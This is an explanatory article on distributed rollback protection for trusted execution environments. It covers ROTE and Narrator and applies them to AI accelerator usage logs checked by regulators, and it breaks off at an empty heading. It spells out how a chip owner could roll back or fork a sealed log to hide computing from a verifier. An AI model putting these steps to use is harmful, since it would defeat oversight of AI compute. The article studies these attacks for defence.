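# Distributed rollback protection: keeping trusted state fresh through a quorum of nodes

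## Why can a secure chip be tricked into accepting old state, and how can other nodes help?

Distributed rollback protection keeps a restarted program from resuming on out-of-date data. Several computers each hold, in working memory, a short record of how far the program's saved data has advanced. After a restart, the program requests that record from a set number of them before it relies on what it reads from disk. Researchers developed the technique for cloud computing, where customers run sensitive programs on machines that somebody else controls. Proposed AI chips that record their own use would need the same protection, because the record would sit on equipment belonging to the company or state whose activity it describes.

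These programs run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that runs known code and prevents the machine's operator from using software to read or alter it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs on server processors, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a confidential-computing mode with a similar purpose. An enclave is one running instance of trusted code inside a TEE. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which code an enclave is running. The hardware uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement containing a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the loaded code.

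An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so it must store any data it needs after a restart on an ordinary disk that the operator controls. It protects this data by sealing it, which means encrypting and authenticating it with a key known only to the TEE. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that in SGX, the sealing key depends on the machine and on the identity of either the enclave's code or its developer. The same code on the same machine therefore always gets the same key. This allows an enclave to recover its data after an honest restart, but it also means the enclave can open an old file as readily as a new one.

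### Restoring entry 100

One example is an accelerator, a chip that trains and runs AI models, with a permanent identity key but no rewritable nonvolatile memory. This means it has no storage of its own that can be changed and also survives a power cut. Trusted code on the chip measures how much computing the chip does and records it in a usage log every hour. The owner, who possesses and operates the chip, supplies the disk that holds the log. An outside verifier (a regulator, a chip maker or a treaty partner) relies on the log to learn how much the owner has computed.

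The log is a hash chain in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so the last hash determines the whole history. The owner can falsify the log as follows.

1. The log reaches entry 100. The chip seals it and writes it to the disk, and the owner makes a copy of the file.
2. The chip keeps working and the log grows to entry 500. The owner does nothing unusual during this time.
3. The owner cuts the power. The chip's working memory, which held the hash of entry 500, goes blank.
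4. The owner replaces the file on the disk with the copy from entry 100 and switches the chip back on.
5. The chip derives its sealing key, decrypts the file, verifies the authentication code and recomputes the chain from entry 1 to entry 100. Every check passes, and the chip appends a new entry 101.

In a rollback attack, an attacker gives a restarted enclave an older, validly sealed state as if it were the latest. Here, the attack has removed four hundred hours of computing from the record.

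The encryption kept the owner from reading the log, and the authentication code would have exposed a single changed byte, but neither shows whether the file is current. The chip did write the file, and it has nothing to compare it with. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a TEE can check that it wrote a sealed state at some time in the past, but cannot determine whether that state is the most recent one. The hash chain would expose an entry missing from the middle, but a chain cut off after entry 100 still passes verification.

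The verifier cannot fix this by asking for a new signature either. It could send the chip a random number (a nonce) and require a signature over that number and the log's last hash. This stops the owner from replaying an old signature, but the restarted chip will still produce a new signature over the old hash. Timestamps also fail, because a log that ends on 3 March looks the same whether the owner erased the later entries or left the chip switched off. A verifier that had already received the hash of entry 300 would notice that entries were missing, so some trace of the newer entries has to survive in a place the owner cannot rewrite.

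*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that current commercial accelerators, including the H100, lack built-in sealed logging and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress their counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists H100 counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption that designers could adapt. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes signing such measurements with a device-specific key. The signature establishes which chip produced a measurement, but it does not prevent rollback.

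The assumption that a chip has no rewritable memory may be too pessimistic for some chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) analyzed the same attack on a licensing scheme in which a chip must record the licenses it has used, and concluded that signing the record does not prevent the owner from reloading an earlier one. Petrie also infers that the H100 must contain some secure nonvolatile memory, since Nvidia's documentation describes protection against loading old firmware. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. If it consists of eFuses, bits that the chip can set once and never clear, Petrie guesses that tens or perhaps hundreds remain unused. A hundred spare bits would allow a hundred increments, so a log updated hourly would use them up in a little over four days.

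The same harm can occur outside usage logs. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of the messaging service Signal, which lets users recover a secret key with a short PIN and limits wrong guesses by saving a count of attempts. A cloud provider that wanted the key could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the earlier count and repeat the process indefinitely.

In a forking attack, which is closely related to rollback, the operator runs two copies of the same enclave or shows different parties different histories. For example, the owner of the accelerator could keep both files after the restart, one in which entry 101 records the real work and one in which it records an idle hour. The two logs agree up to entry 100 and then diverge, and each is valid on its own. According to Briongos and colleagues, SGX doesn't limit how many enclaves with the same code an operator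 can launch on one machine, and it has no mechanism for telling them apart.

### A counter on the same machine

The obvious fix is to give the chip a monotonic counter, a stored number that can be raised but never lowered. Each time the chip writes a log entry, it raises the counter and stores the new value in the entry. After a restart, it compares the counter with the latest value in the restored file. If the file's value is 100 and the counter is at 500, the chip rejects the file as out of date.

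Monotonic counters have a weakness even in theory. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) that a crash between raising the counter and saving the state leaves the two out of step, so a power failure can make an honest operator look exactly like an attacker. Programs can work around this with more complex saving procedures. Using a counter also doesn't guarantee protection against forking. Of the 72 SGX applications that Briongos and colleagues examined, 14 were open to attack by cloned enclaves, and three of those 14 already used a monotonic counter to stop rollback.

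*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured the counter service that Intel used to offer SGX enclaves. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the machine, and reading one took 60 to 140. The flash memory that stored the counters wore out after about 1.05 million writes, so a program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would wear out its counter in a few days, and one that saved every minute would do so in two years. Reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery that maintains the motherboard's settings, erased every counter on the machine.

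Such counters are too slow for a bank or a database, but a usage log is less demanding. At one entry an hour, 1.05 million writes would last more than a century, although a log with an entry every second would reach the limit in 12 days. A verifier should worry more about the battery, because the counters sat in a flash chip on the motherboard, outside the processor, and in the running example the motherboard belongs to the party with a motive to erase them. A carefully written enclave would halt if its counter were gone, so the log would stop and the owner would have an innocent explanation. These figures come from one Intel product on ordinary computers, and a counter designed for accelerators might do better. However, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that engineers designed existing monotonic counters and nonvolatile memories for other threats,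 and calls for rigorous testing before anyone relies on them here.

Intel has since withdrawn most of the service, removing it from all Linux machines with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. Server hardware does not offer it. A support representative, replying to Jangid__Mohit_Kumar on Intel's community forum, explained that the counters depended on a management engine that client computers have but servers generally lack, and that servers are the main market for SGX. The service lasted longer on Windows, but Intel (2026) expects to end updates for its Windows development kit and platform software by the end of 2026.

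The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found on many motherboards, offers a substitute. According to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), its counters can be incremented only about ten times a second and wear out after 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. *RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) explains that some of this slowness is deliberate, because manufacturers limit the rate so that nobody can push a counter past its maximum and back to zero.

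They also object that a counter belongs to one processor or motherboard, so a program cannot safely move to another machine and take its counter along. This matters a good deal to cloud companies. It matters less for a usage log, which describes one particular chip anyway, but the evidence of freshness still depends on a single piece of hardware in a single place.

### Asking a quorum

If the chip cannot store the latest position, something else can. Petrie suggests a version of this for chips without secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it sends the regulator a request containing random data and does no work until it receives a signed authorization. One remote service is enough to defeat the attack on the log, but it is also a single point of failure, an objection Brandenburger and colleagues raise to proposals for a central service of this type. If the service is down, every chip that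 depends on it stops.

Matetic and colleagues proposed spreading rollback protection across machines that already have TEEs. They argued that one platform cannot efficiently prevent rollback by itself, but several can assist one another. In their tests on a fast local network, the protection added only one or two milliseconds to an update.

Each participating chip or server is a node. A group of *n* nodes jointly protects a state, and the quorum *q* is the number of nodes that must answer before the chip accepts a value. In the running example, the chip sends each new entry's number and hash, signed with its identity key, to all *n* nodes. It treats the entry as recorded once *q* of them have acknowledged it. After a restart, the chip asks all *n* nodes for their latest entry number and includes a nonce so that the owner cannot replay old answers. It waits for *q* replies and takes the highest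 number among them. If that number is 500 and the latest entry on the disk is number 100, the chip rejects the disk's state.

The chip has to wait for the acknowledgements before doing more work. Otherwise the owner could unplug the network, compute for a week and restart, and no node would have received the missing entries.

Two properties describe how well this works. Safety is the guarantee that the chip never accepts a stale value as current. Liveness is the guarantee that requests eventually get an answer. Both follow from counting. Let *W* be the *q* nodes that acknowledged the last entry and *R* the *q* nodes that reply after the restart. Together they cannot include more than *n* different nodes, so the number they have in common is

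|*W* ∩ *R*| = |*W*| + |*R*| − |*W* ∪ *R*| ≥ *q* + *q* − *n* = 2*q* − *n*.

Every node in this overlap received the latest entry and is replying. A compromised node, meaning one whose signing key or trusted code the attacker controls, may return an old entry instead, but it cannot forge a newer one because each entry carries the chip's signature. One uncompromised node in the overlap is enough to reveal the latest entry, so the answer is safe if fewer than 2*q* − *n* nodes are compromised. The group is live if at most *n* − *q* nodes are unavailable, since *q* must remain to reply.

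Suppose *n* = 3 and *q* = 2, with nodes X, Y and Z. Any two quorums then share at least 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 node. The owner controls the network and blocks all messages to Z after entry 100, so only X and Y acknowledge entry 500. After the restart, the owner blocks X. The chip receives 500 from Y and 100 from Z, and accepts 500. If no node is compromised, the owner cannot make the chip accept old state by cutting off any one node, and the group keeps working while any one node is down.

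Now suppose the owner controls Y and blocks the same messages as before. Y returns entry 100. Z, which is honest, also returns entry 100 because it never received a later one. The chip has two matching replies, so it accepts the old file. Safety requires fewer compromised nodes than the overlap, and the overlap here is one node, so the chip is safe only if no node is compromised.

Raising the quorum to all three nodes would fix the safety problem, but the chip could not start while any node was offline. A larger group of nodes eases this trade-off.

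| Group size *n* | Quorum *q* | Minimum overlap 2*q* − *n* | Compromised nodes before safety fails | Most nodes that can be unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

To stay safe with *f* compromised nodes and keep working with *u* unavailable ones, a group of *n* nodes with quorum size *q* needs 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1 and *q* ≤ *n* − *u*. Substituting the largest permitted quorum, *q* = *n* − *u*, into the first condition gives *n* ≥ *f* + 2*u* + 1. Matetic and colleagues give the smallest such group, *n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1, as the size for ROTE. A compromised node can also refuse to reply, as Decentralized Thoughts (2023) points out, so a group that must keep working despite its compromised members needs *u* ≥ *f*, and hence at least 3*f* + 1 nodes, which is four nodes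 when one is compromised.

For a cloud customer, liveness is mostly the provider's concern. Angel and colleagues observe that a dishonest provider can always refuse to run the customer's program, whatever the protocol. The incentives in the accelerator example favor the verifier more. The chip waits for its quorum before working, so an owner who cuts it off from the quorum loses the use of it.

All these counts assume that a node that acknowledged entry 500 still holds it when the chip queries it. But the nodes may be chips of the same kind, which lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off. In the earlier group of three with no compromised member, X and Y hold entry 500 and Z holds entry 100. If the owner restarts Y and restores its old sealed copy, Y will return entry 100. With X blocked, the chip then receives entry 100 from both Y and Z and accepts the stale log. Y also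 can't safely recover by querying a quorum and adopting the newest value it receives. Keshavarzi and colleagues describe this approach as fundamentally unsafe.

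## How does ROTE keep one machine's counter in the memory of others?

Matetic and colleagues designed ROTE for servers with Intel's SGX. Each machine in the group stores the counters of all the others, and every counter is kept in working memory. ROTE assumes that the attacker can restart any machine at will, so a machine may lose a value it has just acknowledged. When a machine raises its counter, it therefore contacts the others twice before it treats the update as complete. The second contact detects any machine that has restarted since the first.

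### One rollback enclave per machine

A server may run many protected programs at once, such as a payment service, a database and a usage log. Matetic and colleagues call each one an application-specific enclave, or application enclave. They put the code for contacting a group of remote machines into a separate system service, the rollback enclave, so that developers don't each have to write it. Each machine runs one rollback enclave. An application enclave uses a small built-in ROTE library to call the local rollback enclave to raise or read a counter. The library and the rollback enclaves belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), the code and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

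Each rollback enclave keeps two tables. The local table has a counter for every application enclave on its own machine. The group table has one counter for each machine in the group, and a machine's counter increases whenever any application counter on that machine increases. The rollback enclave seals its local table together with its machine counter and saves them to disk.

This arrangement keeps network traffic small. Suppose a server runs a usage log that has saved its state 500 times and a payment service that has saved its state 80 times. The server's machine counter stands at 580, and the other machines store only that number. If the server restarts and its sealed file also contains 580, the file is the newest one, and the two application counters inside it are current.

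Only one machine raises a given machine counter, while the others store and report it. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on recovering groups of TEE servers after a rollback, therefore describes ROTE's counter as a register with a single writer and many readers. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents a later system of the same type and explains that the machines don't need a consensus protocol, because a program can decide the order of its own updates. In a consensus protocol, the machines elect a leader and agree on one order for everybody's requests, which would add a good deal of code to the TCB.

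### The administrator and the attacker

In ROTE, a trusted administrator decides which machines belong to the group and sets it up before it starts work. Niu and colleagues count this as a weakness, because a system meant to remove trust in the cloud provider then depends on trusting another single party. The administrator's main job is to make sure that only one group exists. With two groups, an attacker could connect a program to one, let it run, and then connect a second copy to the other, where the counters would show a different history. If the owner of the accelerators in the usage-log example were also the administrator, the counter protocol would not stop the owner from doing this.

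Once the group exists, ROTE assumes an attacker who controls all ordinary software on every machine, including the operating system, and decides when enclaves start and stop. The attacker can reboot machines and read, delay, replay or drop any message between them. The attacker can also break into the SGX hardware of some machines, and these compromised nodes may sign false statements about what they have stored.

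ROTE protects a machine's counter only if its processor is uncompromised. An attacker who has broken into the processor can make it sign any counter or log entry, however many of the assisting machines are honest. ROTE is meant for an uncompromised machine that has lost the contents of its memory and must rely on other machines, a few of which may return false values.

### Raising the counter

In an example with five machines, A to E, machine A runs only the usage log, so its machine counter equals the number of the latest entry. The other four assist it, and A needs answers from three of them. The log is about to move from entry 499 to entry 500.

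1. The log enclave asks A's rollback enclave to raise its counter.
2. The rollback enclave changes the log's number in the local table to 500 and raises the machine counter to 500.
3. It signs the new machine counter and sends it to B, C, D and E.
4. Each machine that receives the value writes it into its group table and sends back an echo, a message that repeats the value.
5. After receiving three echoes, A checks them and returns each one to the machine that sent it.
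6. Each of these machines compares the returned echo with the value now in its memory. If the two agree, it sends a final acknowledgement.
7. After three final acknowledgements, A's rollback enclave accepts the new state, seals it and saves it to disk.
8. The rollback enclave notifies the log enclave, which accepts entry 500, seals it with the counter value and saves it as well.

### Reading it back after a restart

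A's rollback enclave loses its tables when it restarts. It first sets up new session keys, the temporary keys that encrypt its traffic with the other machines. Then it requests its sealed file from the operating system and extracts the machine counter. The operating system could supply any file, so the enclave also requests the counter from the group. Each assisting machine replies with the signed values it holds for A and all the other machines. A takes the highest value reported for its own counter and compares it with the one in the file. If they match, it saves its state again and resumes work. It uses the other signed values to refill its group table so that it can assist the rest of the group again.

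The new session keys also help prevent forking. According to Niu and colleagues, a session key serves as a rollback enclave's identity. When a restarted copy sets up new keys with the group, the keys of any older copy on the same machine stop working.

An application enclave goes through a similar check when it starts. It gets its sealed file from the operating system, extracts the counter and requests the current value from the local rollback enclave. Before replying, the rollback enclave checks its own machine counter with the group, even if it has been running without interruption. Matetic and colleagues describe a forking attack that makes this necessary, in which the operating system sends all updates to one copy of the rollback enclave and all reads to another. Without the check, which shows that the second copy's table is out of date, that copy would return an old value.

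Matetic and colleagues argue for the security of this design in two stages. They first assume that a rollback enclave has access to a perfect store, which always returns the last counter written to it. The operating system can offer the enclave the latest sealed file, the previous one or an arbitrary one, but the enclave continues only if the counter in the file matches the one in the store, and otherwise halts. They then argue that a group of machines can replace the perfect store, despite restarts, forks and compromised members. This second stage is harder, and it depends on the extra round of messages and the size of the group.

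### What the second round prevents

Suppose ROTE stopped after the echoes, and A treated entry 500 as recorded once three machines had echoed it. An attacker who controls the network and can restart machines could exploit this without breaking into any processor.

All four assistants hold 499. The attacker lets A's message through to B but holds back the messages to C, D and E. B stores 500 and sends its echo, and the attacker then restarts B. B rebuilds its group table from C, D and E, which have not received the new value, so it returns to 499. Next the attacker delivers the message to C, waits for the echo and restarts C. C rebuilds its table from B, D and E and also returns to 499. Finally the attacker lets D receive the message and reply.

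A now has echoes from B, C and D, but only D still holds 500. The attacker restarts A and blocks D. The three remaining machines all report 499, and A accepts the old file. Keshavarzi and colleagues construct a case with three nodes in which a single restart is enough for a rollback. One lost update means losing an hour of computing for a log with hourly entries, but in the payment service it lets a customer spend the same money twice.

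With the second round, A returns the echoes before it accepts anything. B and C compare the echoes with their own memory, which holds 499, and withhold the final acknowledgement. A receives one acknowledgement instead of three, so the update does not complete and the log enclave does not continue.

If B, C and D all confirm, each of them held 500 from its echo to its confirmation, so all three held it at the moment A returned the echoes. If B restarts after that moment, it needs replies from three of the other four machines. At least one of those three must be C or D, so B can recover the new value. Niu and colleagues give the same reason for the extra round in general terms. The older broadcast protocols on which ROTE builds use a single round, but they do not have to deal with members that restart and recover, or with an attacker who uses the recovery to roll them back.

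### How many machines the group needs

ROTE's group has the minimum size found earlier, *n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1 for *f* compromised and *u* unreachable nodes. Here *n* counts only the machines that help A, because A's own memory is blank after a restart.

The worst case shows where each term comes from. When A raises its counter, *u* nodes are unreachable and keep the old value. When A later restarts, those nodes are back, but a different *u* nodes are unreachable, and these are all sound nodes that hold the new value. The *f* compromised nodes take part on both occasions, acknowledging the new value and then reporting the old one. For A to find out the truth, at least one more node must have been present both times and be sound. Adding these up gives

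*n* = *u* + *f* + 1 + *u* = *f* + 2*u* + 1.

A can wait for all but *u* of them, so the quorum is

*q* = *n* − *u* = *f* + *u* + 1.

Two quorums of this size share at least *f* + 1 nodes, one more than the attacker has compromised.

With *f* = 1 and *u* = 1, the group needs four assisting nodes and a quorum of three, as in the example above. Suppose B, C and D confirm entry 500 while E is unreachable. A then restarts, when E is reachable again but B is not. C, which is compromised, reports 499. E also reports 499, because that is the last value it received. D reports 500. A uses the highest value that carries its own signature, so it rejects the old file.

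With *f* = 1 and *u* = 2, the group needs six assisting nodes, B to G, and a quorum of four. B, C, D and E confirm entry 500 while F and G are unreachable. After the restart, B and C are unreachable, D is compromised and reports a false value, and F and G report the old value because they missed the update. Only E reports 500, and again one report is enough. The two additional machines let the group survive one more outage, still with at most one compromised node. Tolerating another compromised node requires only one extra machine, because the formula includes *u* twice and *f* once.

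### All-or-nothing rollback

Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can break the integrity of a program's data only by resetting all participating platforms to their initial state, an attack they call all-or-nothing rollback. The attacker cannot return only one log to entry 100, because a successful rollback takes the whole group back to when the administrator set it up, and every program on every machine then starts again from nothing.

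The claim holds only within the limits of the formula. If more than *f* nodes are compromised, the overlap may contain no uncompromised node, and a selective rollback becomes possible again. Within those limits, the property is strong for the cases Matetic and colleagues had in mind, such as an account with a balance of 300. A customer sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, restores the state from before both payments, and sends another 100 to a third person. Resetting the entire group would undo the first two payments, but it would also wipe out every other account, and the bank would almost certainly notice.

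This reasoning applies less well to a usage log. Its owner may be willing to lose the whole record, especially if they can blame a power failure. ROTE's group keeps the live counters in working memory, so if every machine loses power at once, none can supply them. A verifier who had already received a later entry would see that the group had started over, but could not use the counters to determine whether the outage was an accident or to restore the missing entries.

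### Measured speed

Matetic and colleagues timed ROTE's updates and reads in three experiments. They first tested small groups on a local network, then groups spread across different parts of the world, and finally used a simulation to estimate how a larger local group would perform. Niu and colleagues later measured ROTE's updates to compare them with their own system's.

| Test | Group size | Time per operation |
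|---|---|---|
| Local network | 2 to 4 nodes | under 3 ms |
| Geographically distributed | 2 to 6 nodes | roughly 0.2 to 1.4 s |
| Local network, simulated | up to 20 nodes | under about 3 ms |
| Local network, measured by Niu and colleagues | 5 nodes | 4.32 ms (update) |

The claim that ROTE adds only one or two milliseconds to an update is based on the first experiment. The simulation suggests that a group could grow to 20 nodes without slowing down much, since A contacts all of its assistants at the same time. The simulation is weaker evidence than the measured groups because nobody ran 20 machines.

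Niu and colleagues measured a slower time, 4.32 milliseconds per update, in a somewhat different test. They used four desktop computers, some running more than one node, and set the network delay to about one millisecond per round trip. Two round trips account for about half of the total. The total also includes sealing and saving 10 kilobytes of application data, which took about 0.43 milliseconds without rollback protection. ROTE raises a counter one step at a time, so this time corresponds to 231 updates a second, compared with 81 for a TPM counter in the same comparison.

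When the machines are far apart, an update can take more than a second, which is slower than the Intel hardware counter that ROTE was supposed to improve on. That delay would rule out a widely spread group for a payment service, but it would hardly affect a usage log with one entry an hour. A log with an entry every second could fall behind unless the chip combined several entries into one update. For accelerators, the choice between a nearby group and a widely spread one matters because machines in a single building are fast but usually share an owner and a power supply.

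### Where ROTE can stall or fail

Keshavarzi and colleagues accept that writing to a quorum and then checking with the same quorum is safe, but object that it may never finish. Suppose that, in the group of four assistants, B, C and D send echoes and E is slow. D then goes offline before A returns its echo. B and C confirm, and by now E is available too, so there are as many working nodes as the formula requires, but the confirmation from D never arrives. A could start again with B, C and E, but it would get stuck again if one of them dropped out between the rounds. Requiring a minimum number of working nodes does not guarantee that the same three will be reachable in both rounds.

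On a local network where two rounds take a few milliseconds, a failure in that gap should be rare, and a second attempt will usually succeed. The objection is stronger for distant groups, whose rounds are longer and whose connections are less reliable. An attacker who controls the network can stop the updates anyway. The defect hurts honest operators, who in the accelerator example would lose computing time because the chip waits for its quorum before it continues.

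Compromised nodes that refuse to answer can also stall the group. With *f* = 2 and *u* = 1, there are five assisting nodes and a quorum of four. If both compromised nodes stop answering, only three remain, and A can neither raise its counter nor recover it. To keep running in this case, the group needs the 3*f* + 1 nodes calculated in Decentralized Thoughts, here seven with a quorum of five. An operator who cares only about safety can choose the smaller group and accept that two compromised members could halt it.

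Permanent failures cause the same problem more slowly. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for analyzing private data inside TEEs, notes that ROTE, unlike Nimble, has no mechanism for changing the group's membership, and calls such a mechanism critical for production systems. In a fixed group with *u* = 2, a machine that breaks down permanently uses up half of the allowance for outages. After a second such breakdown, a single reboot stops every counter. A data center that replaces its hardware every few years would eventually reach that point even without an attack.

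ROTE raises the counter before the application saves its new state, so, as with a hardware counter, an ordinary crash can make the latest saved state look out of date. If the power fails between steps 7 and 8 above, the group holds 500 while the newest file on the disk is entry 499, and the log enclave rejects the file. Niu and colleagues therefore rate ROTE as lacking liveness. Saving the state first would not solve the problem, because, as *Chimera* explains, an attacker could then make the program seal several different states under the same counter value and later restore whichever it preferred. Niu and colleagues avoid both problems in their own system by storing a hash of the state instead of a number.

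*Trust Management as a Service* says that ROTE's protection is considered less robust than that of counters built into the platform, but this depends on the attacker. A group of remote machines can lose its memory in a way that flash storage cannot. However, the owner of a single computer could erase Intel's counters by removing a battery, which would not be enough to defeat ROTE.

The most serious criticism concerns the restart procedure. Niu and colleagues report that an attacker can use it to create two groups that run in parallel, and then roll back or fork the programs that depend on them. This is consistent with the verdict of Keshavarzi and colleagues, who were judging how ROTE writes a counter rather than how a machine rejoins the group. Niu and colleagues propose that a machine contact the other members before it agrees on new session keys with a restarted machine, and proceed only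 if it receives enough replies to show that its own keys are still valid. Without that check, machines that the rest of the group has replaced could admit newcomers and form a second group. The administrator's guarantee that only one group exists would then hold at first but fail after a series of restarts.

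## What does Narrator add, and why does it need a blockchain?

ROTE depends on an administrator to guarantee that only one group exists, and a series of restarts can break that guarantee. Niu and colleagues designed Narrator to fix both weaknesses. It replaces the administrator with a blockchain, an append-only ledger that many parties maintain without having to trust one another. It also fixes the restart procedure and stores a hash of each program's state instead of ROTE's counter.

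### Which faults the group tolerates

Narrator runs on *n* = 2*f* + 1 cloud servers with SGX. Each server has a state enclave, which does the same job as ROTE's rollback enclave. The attacker, who may be the cloud operator, has the same control over software, restarts and messages as in ROTE.

In Narrator, unlike in ROTE, *f* is the number of state enclaves that have crashed, or that have restarted but not finished recovering. Narrator's design does not account for compromised enclaves, because Niu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read or alter any enclave's memory.

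With *f* = 2 there are five state enclaves, A to E. A new value must reach A and two others, and after a restart A needs replies from three of the other four. As few as one of those three may have received the new value. If that machine were compromised, it could report the old value and A would accept an old file. A single compromised processor can therefore defeat Narrator, while a ROTE group can add members to tolerate some compromised processors.

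### An attack with two genuine groups

The quorum arithmetic so far applies within one group. Suppose the owner in the usage-log example starts two state enclaves on each of the machines A to E and connects them into two separate groups. Both groups run the correct code on real SGX processors, so both pass remote attestation.

1. The owner starts two copies of the log enclave on machine A. The first registers with group 1 and the second with group 2. Neither group has a record for it yet, so both logs start empty.
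2. The owner sends all training jobs to the first copy. After 500 hours its log contains 500 entries of heavy computing, and group 1 holds the matching record.
3. The second copy has nothing to do. Its log contains 500 idle hours, and group 2 holds the matching record.
4. When the verifier connects, the owner directs the connection to the second copy. That copy checks its log with group 2, which correctly confirms that it is the latest.

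No enclave has accepted an old state, and no node has returned a false value. A larger quorum wouldn't help, because the two groups never exchange messages. The verifier needs a way to tell that group 2 should not exist.

### What the ledger records

Narrator settles this when the group first starts.

1. The cloud provider picks one state enclave as the leader. The choice does not affect security, since the leader and each of the others check one another's code by remote attestation.
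2. Every state enclave generates a signing key. The leader collects the public keys and sends the full list to all members.
3. Each state enclave computes an identifier for its machine, which can be a hash of its sealing key, and looks it up in the ledger. If the ledger already has an entry under that identifier, the enclave stops.
4. Otherwise the enclave writes an entry that contains the identifier and a hash of the list of public keys. It begins to serve applications only after it has received and verified a signed receipt from the ledger.

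The sealing key depends on the machine and the code, so a second state enclave on machine A computes the same identifier as the first. It finds the existing entry and stops, so group 2 never forms.

The operator could answer the lookup in step 3 with an outdated copy of the ledger that lacks the entry. The second enclave would then go on to step 4, but the ledger would refuse its write, because the first party to write under an identifier reserves it for its own signing key and the second enclave has a different key. The second enclave would then have no receipt, and it cannot start without one.

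Each machine thus contacts the ledger only twice, for one lookup and one write. The ledger contains no counters, hashes of application state or log entries. Earlier proposals put every state update on a blockchain, but Niu and colleagues point out that a Bitcoin transaction can take up to an hour to confirm and cost an average of $1.60 at the time. At that price, hourly log entries for one accelerator would cost about $14,000 a year, although many chips could share that cost by combining their hashes in one transaction. The delay would be harder to avoid, since the chip has to wait for confirmation before it continues.

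The entries are tied to machines, so they rule out a second group only on the same machines. An owner with five more servers could register another group on those, since they have no entries yet. The log enclave on a new server couldn't open A's sealed files, but it could start a fresh log. A verifier would still have to know which machine, or which accelerator, each log is supposed to describe.

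### Recording a state before acting on it

ROTE can lose track of a program that crashes between raising its counter and saving its state. Narrator avoids this by saving the state first and recording a hash that matches only one state. In the usage log, the current state is the log up to entry 499, and the new input is the next hour's measurement.

1. The log enclave seals its current state together with the new input and saves both to disk.
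2. It hashes the two and sends this hash, the state digest, to the state enclave on its machine.
3. The state enclave saves its own state in the same way and sends a digest of it to the whole group.
4. The members store the digest in memory and send echoes.
5. After *f* + 1 echoes, counting its own, the state enclave sends a second message. A member acknowledges this message only if it echoed the first.
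6. After *f* + 1 acknowledgements, the state enclave notifies the log enclave, which now appends entry 500 and releases any output.

If the power fails between steps 5 and 6, the disk already contains everything the log enclave needs to recover. After restarting, the enclave finds that the saved state and input match the digest in the group, and processes the input again. This works only if the program always produces the same result from the same state and input, so any random values it uses must be part of the saved input.

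Narrator records each input with the group before the enclave processes it. Niu and colleagues considered processing the input first and recording the result afterwards, but this would have let an attacker submit a password guess, measure how long the enclave took to process it, and restart the enclave before it recorded the attempt. By repeating this, the attacker could learn about the password without using up any guesses.

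### Reading and restarting

When an application enclave needs to check a file, the local state enclave first checks its own state with the group, as in ROTE. It waits for *f* + 1 replies and takes the digest with the highest index. If that digest matches its own state, the state enclave returns the application's digest. To save messages during normal work, an application can include its current digest in an update request, and the state enclaves return an error if that digest is out of date.

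A restarted state enclave recovers in four steps:

1. It sets up new session keys with the other members. Each of them first makes the check that ROTE lacks, which here requires responses from at least *f* members.
2. It collects the latest digests for itself and for all the others from *f* + 1 working members.
3. It raises an attempt number attached to its own digest and sends the digest through both rounds of the update again, so that at least *f* + 1 members hold it.
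4. It loads its sealed file and compares the file with the digest. If they match, it resumes work.

The attempt number distinguishes updates that share an index because of a crash. Suppose a state enclave crashes while sending digest 500, recovers at 499 and then sends a different digest 500. Some members may hold the first version and some the second, and the higher attempt number identifies the later one. After several crashes in a row, two versions can still have the same index and attempt number. Narrator then stops the recovery because it can't determine which version is current. Niu and colleagues expect this to be rare unless someone is attacking the system.

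### Trusting the ledger, and losing access to it

An enclave must be able to check the blockchain's proof by itself, because the operator controls the enclave's network connection. Bitcoin is unsuitable because its users can never be completely certain that a recent entry will remain, and an enclave would have to keep following the chain to find out. Narrator therefore uses a Byzantine fault-tolerant blockchain, in which a committee with publicly known keys signs every block. The enclave's code includes the information needed to verify those signatures.

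This moves trust from one administrator to a committee, and the protection holds if less than a third of the committee is dishonest. For usage logs, the makeup of the committee would matter a great deal, because an owner who controlled enough seats could obtain receipts for as many groups as it liked.

If the operator cuts off the ledger before the group starts, the state enclaves receive no receipts and never begin to serve. If an enclave crashes after sending its entry but before receiving the receipt, its machine can never join, because a second attempt looks exactly like an attempt to create a second group. Niu and colleagues accept this because initialization happens only once. After initialization, cutting off the ledger has no effect, since updates, reads and restarts don't use it.

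Losing the whole group is much worse. According to *TeeDAO* (2026), distributed TEE nodes can help one another keep their state fresh when not all of them have crashed. Narrator is stricter, because a restarted enclave needs *f* + 1 others that are already working. If a power cut stops every machine, no enclave can recover, and the machines cannot form a new group because the ledger already has their entries.

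Niu and colleagues don't count a deliberate shutdown of this kind as an attack on safety, since no program resumes from an old state and clients would easily notice the outage. In the accelerator example, this rule would stop an owner from wiping the group's memory and carrying on with the same machines. It would also leave an honest owner with idle accelerators after an ordinary power failure. A new version of the state enclave's code would have a different sealing key and could register again, but whoever could approve that version would have much the same power as ROTE's administrator.

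### Measured speed

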